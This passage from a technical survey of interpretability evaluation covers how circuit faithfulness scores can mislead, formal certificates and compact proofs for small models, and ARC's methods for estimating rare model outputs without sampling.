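For that prompt, unfaithfulness also changed erratically as the circuit grew. It was 0.267 with only 31 edges but about 80 at a larger size. This can happen when some components push the model away from the right answer. If a small circuit omits one component that raises the right answer's score by 3 and another that lowers it by 3, the two errors cancel, and adding only one of the components back makes the score wrong by 3. The IOI circuit contains components that work against the right name, and Shi and colleagues found that its faithfulness likewise rose and fell as they removed edges.

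Wu and colleagues trace the extreme values to the denominator of the formula. Suppose that moving from the corrupted prompt to the original raises the model's preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in probability, by 0.001 and raises the circuit's by 0.021. Unfaithfulness is then 20, although the two preferences differ by only 0.02. In their data, prompts with a denominator close to zero tended to have the highest unfaithfulness and the smallest plain difference between circuit and model. They call the variation "largely benign" and recommend dividing the circuit's average effect by the model's average effect, so that prompts with tiny effects have little influence on the result.

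A circuit's average faithfulness depends heavily on whether the effects are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's effect is 8 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 8 and 1.1. Dividing the averages gives a faithfulness of 112 per cent, which describes this circuit better than the 600 per cent from averaging the two ratios.

This is a good answer to the most extreme percentages, but errors of opposite sign still cancel in the recommended ratio. It also doesn't explain the failures that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, because KL divergence has no such denominator and the circuit named the wrong person. A researcher could avoid both problems by reporting the plain difference between circuit and model on each prompt, along with the largest difference.

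### One task, several mechanisms

Another defence is that the circuit is right but the prompts were too varied for one circuit to cover. Rai and colleagues tested whether a faithfulness score would reveal this. They mixed sums with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then says what one box contains. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on sums alone had a faithfulness of 0.92 on sums and −0.17 on boxes. A circuit found on boxes alone scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on sums. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28 per cent appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the sums circuit and 55 per cent only in the boxes circuit. It was largely two circuits put together, which could not be seen from its high faithfulness scores.

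Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks, by writing variants that changed the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. One IOI variant, for example, had three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, always keeping 5 per cent of the model's edges, and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. Scores vary somewhat with the choice of test prompts, so they estimated this noise by repeatedly resampling the test sets. They counted a failure only when the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than the noise.

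The comparison covered 136 pairs of variants across three models and four tasks. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. For IOI alone, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. One of the largest drops in faithfulness was in entity binding, where a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

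The noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of discovery prompts, which also affects the edges a method selects. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of varying the discovery prompts. In their main task, copying, a model that has seen a sequence such as A B C D and later sees A B C again should produce D. They changed only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models and obtained 75 circuits.

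Circuits from different bands shared slightly fewer edges than circuits from the same band, but even repeated runs on the same band selected noticeably different edges, so this is weak evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently. When the researchers added the edges found only for one band to a core common to all conditions, accuracy on the other bands improved 81 to 97 per cent as much as accuracy on that band. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected separate mechanisms in these models, which shows that the tests can find a difference, at least when it is large.

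Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between GPT-2's circuits for two groups of sentence templates, and concluded that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits can share few edges and still do the same job, which makes the low overlap weaker evidence for separate mechanisms. But Wu and colleagues also report a case in which the circuit from one sentence failed on another. The model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one, while the borrowed circuit gave it a probability 0.22 lower. These are differences rather than ratios, so a small denominator can't explain the failure.

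Rai and colleagues' transfer tests also measure what circuits do, not just which edges they share. Bayat Makou and colleagues found one-way transfer too. In their largest model, rare-word circuits were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, but common-word circuits were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rare ones. They attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Size can't explain Rai and colleagues' one-way results, because their circuits all kept the same share of the model's edges. Changing the pattern of an input often changes the mechanism, but changing only the words within a fixed pattern seems not to.

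Measured faithfulness also depends on how components are switched off. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains at least one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A circuit can therefore look faithful because of edges outside it.

The choice of prompts explains some of the failures. A circuit found on one template can be right about that template, and the mistake is then to call it the circuit for the whole task. But using it on new text is a distribution shift, and users can't tell from its original score how much less faithful it will be. The choice of prompts also doesn't explain the IOI circuit's errors on prompts about kisses and necklaces, because those prompts came from the task's own templates.

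Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each, then finding one circuit per group. The method helps most where the mechanisms are clearly different. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, it mostly separated the two variants without using the labels. In the other 129 pairs, the grouping wasn't consistently more informative than a random split.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

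Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, checked how often it picks the wrong one. They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four tasks in pretrained models, including IOI and greater-than. Every circuit for a task had the same size, 963 edges in the case of IOI. For each pair of circuits from the same method, they found which had the lower average KL divergence on 100 prompts, and which more often gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts. (For greater-than, they counted correct answers instead.)

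With resample ablation, the circuit with the lower divergence gave the worse answers in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. The range was 18.8 to 46.2 per cent with mean ablation and 37.6 to 44.1 per cent with zero ablation. Choosing between the two circuits at random would be wrong in at most half of the pairs.

The resample ablation results are less serious than they sound. On average, the preferred circuit gave the right answer only one or two percentage points less often. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts, each with three corrupted versions. For a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300, so some of these reversals may be chance. The two measures also test different things, since a circuit can get every top answer right while its probabilities are far off. The published IOI circuit gave the model's answer 99 per cent of the time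 in these tests, which is compatible with rare but serious errors.

Other reversals are too large to dismiss in this way. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping edges in and out of the published ones. On the greater-than task, zero ablation misranked 53.4 per cent of the pairs, and the circuits it ranked higher were on average 25.5 points less accurate. However, the accuracy test always used resample ablation. If different ablations test different tasks, as Miller and colleagues argue, part of this gap comes from the difference between the two tests, and the gap alone doesn't show that the zero-ablation ranking was wrong about the mechanism.

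Geng and colleagues think ablation itself causes many of the reversals. The components in a circuit normally work with signals from the rest of the model, and ablation replaces those signals with ones that may not fit the prompt. A circuit can then score better because it tolerates the replacements. To test this, they chose 100 pairs in which the wrong preference had persisted on new prompts, and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the preference when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, so luck probably helped in some cases, although the check on new prompts limits this. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of signals was enough, so the choice between two circuits can depend on a small part of the model that neither includes.

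## Proving that an explanation holds for every input

All the circuit tests described so far used a finite number of prompts. These tests can find errors, but only a proof can show that there are no others.

A certificate has to specify the model, the set of inputs, the claim and the error allowed. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan certify circuits by proving that

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{Z}.$$

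$f_G$ is the full network with its trained weights, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of inputs and $\delta$ is the error allowed. The claim is that the circuit $f_C$ gives the same output scores as the network when everything outside the circuit has a stated value. If anyone retrains the network, the certificate no longer applies.

The size of $\delta$ also affects whether the circuit must prefer the same class as the network. Suppose the network scores "cat" 3 points above "dog". If each of the circuit's scores is within 1 point of the network's, the circuit must prefer "cat" as well. If the scores can differ by 2 points, it might prefer "dog". The certificates that Ladner and Althoff computed for SAEs and transcoders have the same four parts, but each covers only one layer.

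### Too many inputs to check

The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. If the input is four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, there are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possibilities, which a computer can check. With 20 tokens, there are about $10^{36}$. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{4699}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and people often write longer ones. A proof about a realistic model therefore has to cover huge numbers of inputs in a single step, which requires knowing something about the model that holds for all of them.

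### Features that guarantee an output

One kind of explanation has a guarantee built into its definition. A set of features $S$ is sufficient for an input $x$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x' \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S.$$

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that automatically rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. If those two facts are sufficient for rejection, the journal would reject any paper with both, whatever its other features.

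A model that outputs the majority of three bits outputs 1 for the input (1, 1, 0). The first two bits are sufficient for this output, because the majority is 1 whatever the third bit is. The first bit alone is not sufficient, because (1, 0, 0) also starts with 1 but its majority is 0. For (1, 1, 1), any two bits are sufficient, so there are three equally small explanations. Any one of them alone doesn't show that the model ignores the bit it leaves out.

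The first bit alone does better on average. Four inputs start with 1, and the model outputs 1 for three of them. If the four are equally likely, the first bit scores 0.75 on Dasgupta and colleagues' measure of sufficiency. It fails the stricter definition because of the single exception.

Sufficiency is easy to check for this model because it only adds up the bits and compares the total with 2. Models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold are called perceptrons. To check $S$, one sets every feature outside $S$ to the value that does most to change the output and runs the model once. This shortcut doesn't work in a network with hidden layers, because the value of one feature that does most to change the output can depend on the values of the others.

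Barceló and colleagues prove that checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. A single counterexample can refute a wrong set, but no efficient method can confirm every correct one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete), because it combines a search over sets with a search for counterexamples to each set. Both problems can be solved efficiently for perceptrons. For decision trees, checking is easy, but *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that finding the smallest set is NP-hard.

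Finding a set close to the smallest is also hard. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that this holds even if the set may exceed the smallest size by a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of features. The approximation remains NP-hard when the output must stay the same for most completions instead of all of them.

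These results are worst cases over networks, so a particular trained network may still be easy to verify, and existing tools succeed on some small ones. The choice of inputs may be a bigger practical problem. "Every input that agrees with $x$ on $S$" includes images whose other pixels are all random noise. A set of pixels that guarantees the output even for these images may have to be very large, although a much smaller set might be enough for every photograph a camera could take. Like LIME, sufficient sets also can't distinguish two networks that give the same outputs but compute them differently.

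### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of a model's mechanism to avoid checking every input. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

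The researchers found the same mechanism in all the models. The attention head gives each number a weight and copies the numbers into the output in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight. With one 20 and three 19s, however, the 20 gets only about 53 per cent.

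The theorems have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\text{accuracy on } x] \ge b,$$

where $D$ gives every input the same probability. A program computes $b$ from the weights, and a separate argument shows that the program can never return more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They tried 102 proof strategies, including these:

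| Proof strategy | Operations | Average proved bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 |
| Consider three numbers at a time | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Consider two numbers at a time | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| The same, without a trick for combining errors | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |

The three-number proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. The last number needs separate treatment because the model gives its answer at that position. For the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the proof uses all the four-number sequences that end in 25, have 40 as their largest number and otherwise contain 12 or 7 but not both. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model answers 40 on all of these, it also answers 40 on the original input. They also assume the worst possible order instead of checking each one. Together with reusing intermediate results, this makes the proof about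 four million times shorter than running every input, while weakening the bound by less than five percentage points.

The two-number proofs rely on more of the mechanism. A number's weight barely depends on which number comes last, and numbers far below the largest get very little weight. The program can therefore use the worst case for what those small numbers add to the output, instead of checking every combination.

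Assuming the worst about each term separately can make a bound much looser. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms, $y$ and $10 - y$, where $y$ is either 0 or 10. The total is always 10, but each term has a minimum of 0, so adding the minimums proves only that the total is at least 0. The trick in the table moves the predictable part of one term into the other before taking the minimums. In this example it gives the correct total of 10, and in the transformer proofs it doubled the bound.

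More accurate explanations also gave better bounds. Several proofs approximate the attention scores by a single pattern that depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be higher for models that fitted this pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation by how tight a bound and how short a proof it allows. Shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds, as the table shows.

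A proof's advantage over checking every input grows with the size of the problem. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3. The three-number proof took less than two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4 per cent.

### A bound on the average

None of these theorems guarantees the right answer on every input. A bound of 0.953 means the model is right on at least about 16.0 million of the 16.8 million inputs and could be wrong on the other 787,000 or so. The average model is wrong on about 13,000. The program counts only inputs for which it has proved the answer right, but the theorem states just their share of the total.

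*Evaluating Explanations* calls the result a "worst-case bound" on performance. The bound is worst-case in that the proof assigns the most damaging value to everything the explanation leaves out, but the performance it bounds is an average over inputs.

The theorems bound the model's accuracy, so they test the explanation only indirectly. Running the model on every input gives a perfectly tight bound without any explanation. A tight bound that takes little compute to prove is good evidence that someone has understood the mechanism. A loose bound is harder to interpret, because it may come from a bad explanation or from a proof that uses looser estimates than necessary.

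### Why noise loosens the bound

Gross and colleagues identify noise as the main obstacle to larger proofs. A model's attention scores come from multiplying several weight matrices. When the researchers replaced each matrix with its main pattern, the leftover errors, or noise, were small. But they didn't know how those errors combined, so they had to assume the worst combination. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

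A hundred errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. Multiplying through many layers can make the gap between the typical and worst cases far larger. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a network don't compound. If so, better interpretability would not fix the problem, and they suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of typical behaviour.

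### Later compact proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the method to 100 networks that combine two permutations of five objects. They first built an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. Because this network is symmetric, running it on one input gives the margin by which its score for the right answer exceeds its other scores on every input. They then calculated an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised network's. The real network must also be right on any input where the margin exceeds this limit.

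The proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input. It gave a bound of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, but a bound of zero for about half. Many of these failures reflected real deviations from the explanation, which the researchers could identify. A proof based on an earlier explanation gave a bound of zero for every network. The researchers still accept that the earlier explanation contained correct observations, and that they may have assumed the worst more often than necessary.

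In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give a clear example of a good explanation with a loose error bound. They studied transformers that add two numbers and output the remainder after division by 59. The network's MLP computes something close to an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve. For the four main frequencies in one model, the actual error of this approximation was 3 to 5 per cent, but the bound they could prove was 48 to 70 per cent. The proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere, and it can't account for how rectangles that are too large partly cancel out neighbours that are too small.

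Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how one could, in principle, build them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features to rebuild the activations at many layers. Let $\varepsilon_l$ bound the error of the reconstruction at layer $l$. Then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

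where $K_l$ limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input and $\tau_l$ is the new error made in predicting this layer's features from the last layer's. If every layer can double an error and adds 0.1 of its own, the bound after ten layers is about 102. With current crosscoders, the bounds for a whole model are too loose to say anything. For a single MLP layer they are informative.

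Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because the proof follows only the strongest feature at each one. In a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the strongest feature had on average 30 per cent of the total strength at a neuron. Penalising the overlap in training raised this to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. A second-layer crosscoder trained with the penalty kept 63 per cent of its performance when only the strongest feature at each neuron was kept, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. These percentages are averages over text, and a stronger penalty halved the quality of the full reconstruction. The penalty reduces this source of error, but errors still multiply from layer to layer.

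### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad, Katz and Bassan certify individual outputs instead of average accuracy, but only for small image classifiers. Their verifier joins the circuit to the network and bounds the difference between their outputs, much as Ladner and Althoff did for SAEs. Their search starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit matches the network everywhere in a small region around some chosen images.

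They compared this with a search that tests each removal only on sampled images. Each search produced 100 circuits for each of four datasets: small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images for guiding an aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet).

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
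|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits match throughout the region by construction, because the search only makes removals that the verifier can certify. The comparison with the sampled circuits is more informative. Most of the sampled circuits failed close to the images used to find them, and one to three extra components were enough to prevent this. The sampled search took less than a second.

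The researchers also proved, for a fixed set of images, that a circuit's output stays close to the network's when the ablated parts take any values that some image in the region could produce. Of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation, only 33 to 63 per cent met this standard. Such a proof would remove some of the dependence on the ablation method that Miller and colleagues found in language models.

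A certified circuit may still contain parts that contribute nothing. For example, a network might take two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and output 1 if an odd number of its components are 1. Component A equals $x_2$, and components B and C both equal $x_1$, so B and C always cancel. Removing any one of the three changes the output, so a search that tests single removals will keep them all, even though A alone gives the same output. The paper proves that its search avoids this problem if adding components to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Certifying a circuit against changes in both the inputs and the ablation, over suitable regions, guarantees this property.

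The biggest limitation is that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Each certificate also covers only a small region around a particular input, so certifying an explanation for every slight alteration of 100 photographs doesn't guarantee that it holds for a new photograph.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee, which does scale to GPT-2. It concerns the examples used to find a circuit. They repeatedly delete a random share of the examples, run an existing discovery method on the rest, and let the runs vote on each component. A component is certified as in or out if the share of votes for that decision exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With a stated level of confidence, the decision then stays the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

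$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each example. If each run deletes 90 per cent of the examples and the threshold is 95 per cent of the votes, $r$ is 5.

This is a worst-case claim over datasets, and it doesn't guarantee that the circuit matches the model on a given input. The evidence that certification finds better circuits comes from separate experiments. On language tasks including indirect object identification, the certified circuits were at least as accurate as ordinary ones and had up to 80 per cent fewer edges. Discarding components that depend on a few examples seems useful, but it doesn't rule out errors like those the earlier circuit made on prompts about kisses and necklaces.

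### Borrowing from statistical physics

Small errors can grow as they pass through a network, which is a problem for both compact proofs and crosscoder proofs. Greenspan and colleagues call for a guarantee that limits the effect of discarded detail. They propose a research programme to obtain it by adapting renormalisation, a set of methods from physics for describing a system at increasingly coarse scales.

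A magnet contains an enormous number of atoms, each acting as a tiny magnet. A physicist can replace each block of neighbouring atoms with a single average, work out how the blocks affect one another, and repeat this with larger blocks. Some details of the interactions between atoms matter less after each step. If a detail's influence halves every time, ten steps reduce it to about a thousandth, and the physicist can ignore it when predicting how the whole magnet behaves. Other details become more important, so the physicist has to keep them in the coarse description.

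Greenspan and colleagues want to do this for neural networks. A researcher would choose the behaviour to preserve, the error allowed and a scale at which to stop. The method would return a smaller set of features, ranked by importance. If $c$ is the coarse description, $r$ and $r'$ are any two versions of the discarded detail, and $X$ is the behaviour, the guarantee would be

$$|X(c, r) - X(c, r')| \le \varepsilon.$$

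Finding the right scale is harder in a network than in a magnet, where distance provides one. Greenspan and colleagues consider several candidates, including the length of text a feature depends on and how much the activations vary along each direction. Variation alone would not be a safe guide, because a guarantee also has to account for how the rest of the network uses each direction. Activations along some direction might normally stay within 0.01 of their average, but if a later layer multiplies that direction by 1,000, discarding this variation can change the output by 10.

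So far the programme offers analogies and candidate methods, but no certificate for any network. One analogy is that larger sparse autoencoders often split a broad feature, such as "scientist", into features for individual scientists, much as examining a physical system at a finer scale reveals more distinctions. Greenspan and colleagues do not claim that neural networks meet the strict conditions for renormalisation. They expect to establish the guarantee first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and leave open which results from physics will carry over. Networks may also need very many features even at the coarsest useful scale.

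They also describe a stronger and a weaker guarantee. The stronger one would limit the effect of every discarded component. The weaker one, which they consider more achievable, is probabilistic, so it could hold even if a rare combination of discarded details had a large effect.

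## Estimating rare behaviour without waiting to sample it

Proofs about large models are out of reach for now, so developers mostly rely on tests. Suppose someone runs a model on $N$ random inputs drawn from its normal use, and it never fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^N$, which falls below 5 per cent once $p$ is above about $3/N$. So $N$ clean tests give a 95 per cent upper bound of about $3/N$ on the failure rate. Ten thousand clean tests are compatible with 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion clean tests. The same arithmetic applies to an explanation of a model, such as a circuit that has matched the model on every prompt so far.

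Like any average, this bound can fail after a distribution shift. If the inputs that cause failures become 100 times as common, 300,000 failures become 30 million. As Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a sample with no failures can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

### Using the structure of the model

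The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is trying to estimate such probabilities from a model's weights. Its post *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. Suppose also that the structure of the model and its inputs makes the conditions independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, and sampling would need about $10^{18}$ draws to find one. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million draws. (These numbers of draws produce about one hit per event. A precise estimate would need perhaps 100 times as many in either case.)

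The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason they aren't, so unlike a proof, it can be wrong. But it doesn't have to assume that small errors combine in the worst possible way, an assumption that made the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues so loose. Researchers judge the method by comparing its estimates with the results of very large samples, in cases where sampling that much is practical.

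In this research, an explanation is a formal object that an algorithm uses to make its estimate. It may be as large as the network, and no person has to understand it. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's director, Paul Christiano (2026), gives the example of a chess program. A good explanation should make it possible to predict how often the program beats another one, with less computation than playing the games would take, but nobody would learn the rules of chess from it.

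### First tests on language models

Wu and Hilton worked with small trained transformers of one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token, such as "tree", as its most likely next token. Hilton explains in the talk *Low probability estimation* that the inputs were random texts in which each token was independent of the others. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs per input distribution, then gave each method roughly as much computation as 100,000 runs.

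Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the event requires two particular tokens, each with a probability of one in 10,000, so the event has a probability of $10^{-8}$. If the researcher raises both probabilities to one half, the event occurs in a quarter of the draws. Each occurrence is given a weight of $(0.0001/0.5)^2 = 4 \times 10^{-8}$, so the average is still $10^{-8}$. The researcher has to work out which tokens to favour, and Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that raised the target's score.

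Quadratic logit decomposition, the main method based on activations, takes the final-layer activations from $n$ inputs. It splits each one into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. A thousand inputs yield a million artificial activations, some of which may produce the target even if none of the real ones did. The method treats the two parts as independent but ensures only that they are uncorrelated.

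Importance sampling did best, and quadratic logit decomposition beat ordinary sampling. This disappointed ARC, which had hoped that a method based on the model's internals would do best. But quadratic logit decomposition analysed only the last layer, so it made little use of how the model computes its output.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models again and found that the ranking of the methods depends on how one scores the estimates. The 2024 comparison had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

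Their own method works through a series of easier thresholds, like the subset simulation that Huang and colleagues used on saliency maps. It samples artificial activations from a distribution fitted to real ones and keeps those that bring the target token closest to ranking first. It then makes altered copies of these and selects again, repeating both steps until the target ranks first.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. The older method did better under the 2024 scoring rule, which penalises underestimates more heavily. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. Someone screening for catastrophes might reasonably want such a rule, but it can favour a method for being biased towards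 overestimates.

The new method also made some large underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu trace to a poor fit in the tails of the activation distribution. The measured probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025 ARC has organised its work around a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a context, an extra input that stays fixed while $x$ varies. An estimator $G$ has to estimate the average output over $x$. It receives the weights, the context, an explanation $\pi$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation,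 such that for every tolerance

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. The estimator may take at most a constant multiple of the time those runs would take, and the explanation's length may be at most a constant multiple of the number of weights. The estimator must also be mechanistic.

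Without the context, the explanation could state the average output, which would satisfy the formula without explaining anything. A random context prevents this because one explanation has to work for every context, and there can be far too many contexts to list an answer for each. The principle is therefore worst-case over models, since it covers every setting of the weights, but average-case over contexts.

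ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its main rule is that a mechanistic estimator may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes strings of 100 bits, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then tests 100 inputs, and all of them give an output of 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would put it at $100/2^{100}$, because the tests change its estimate for only those 100 inputs. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the other inputs also give 1.

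ARC argues that an estimator under this restriction could still compete with sampling, because any result too unlikely to be chance must have a structural cause, which the explanation can include. For instance, a circuit with 100 input bits might output 1 on 49 per cent of inputs when a simple analysis suggests 50 per cent. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation includes the fact that only the first ten bits affect the output, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of them and get the exact answer.

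But matching sampling would not be enough for rare events. When an event's probability is below about $1/N$, always guessing zero has a smaller expected squared error than estimating the probability from $N$ random runs. An estimator could therefore match the accuracy of $N$ runs while always giving the event a probability of zero. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, including trained ones.

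Researchers must also be able to find the explanation. A second version of the principle requires an algorithm that builds the explanation alongside the network during training, using a similar amount of compute. This version averages over the random choices made in training, so it no longer covers every setting of the weights.

### Wide networks with random weights

ARC's most developed result is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is about multi-layer perceptrons with random weights and Gaussian inputs, meaning that each input number follows a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network without running it.

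The method, cumulant propagation, summarises the distribution of activations with numbers called cumulants, which it tracks from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. At each layer, the algorithm calculates how the weights change the cumulants, then approximates the effect of the activation function.

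If the input to a single ReLU neuron is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Estimating this by sampling instead of using the formula would take about 21,000 draws for a typical error of 1 per cent. The inputs to later layers are no longer exactly Gaussian, but in a wide random network the deviations are small, and the algorithm can track the largest ones. If it tracks cumulants up to order $K$, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows.

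For a fixed depth and a small enough tolerance $\varepsilon$, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time

$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \quad \text{compared with} \quad O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \text{ for sampling.}$$

So the running time is lower by a factor of the width, ignoring constants. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the error is an average over random weights, so it could be larger for an individual network.

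The experiments used ReLU networks. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the algorithms beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets. In some cases they reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

To test rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, which are too few to reliably estimate the probability of events rarer than about one in 5,700. For events 100 times rarer than that, the algorithm's typical error was under 30 per cent of the probability, while sampling's would be about 1,000 per cent. The algorithm was more accurate than every other method tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

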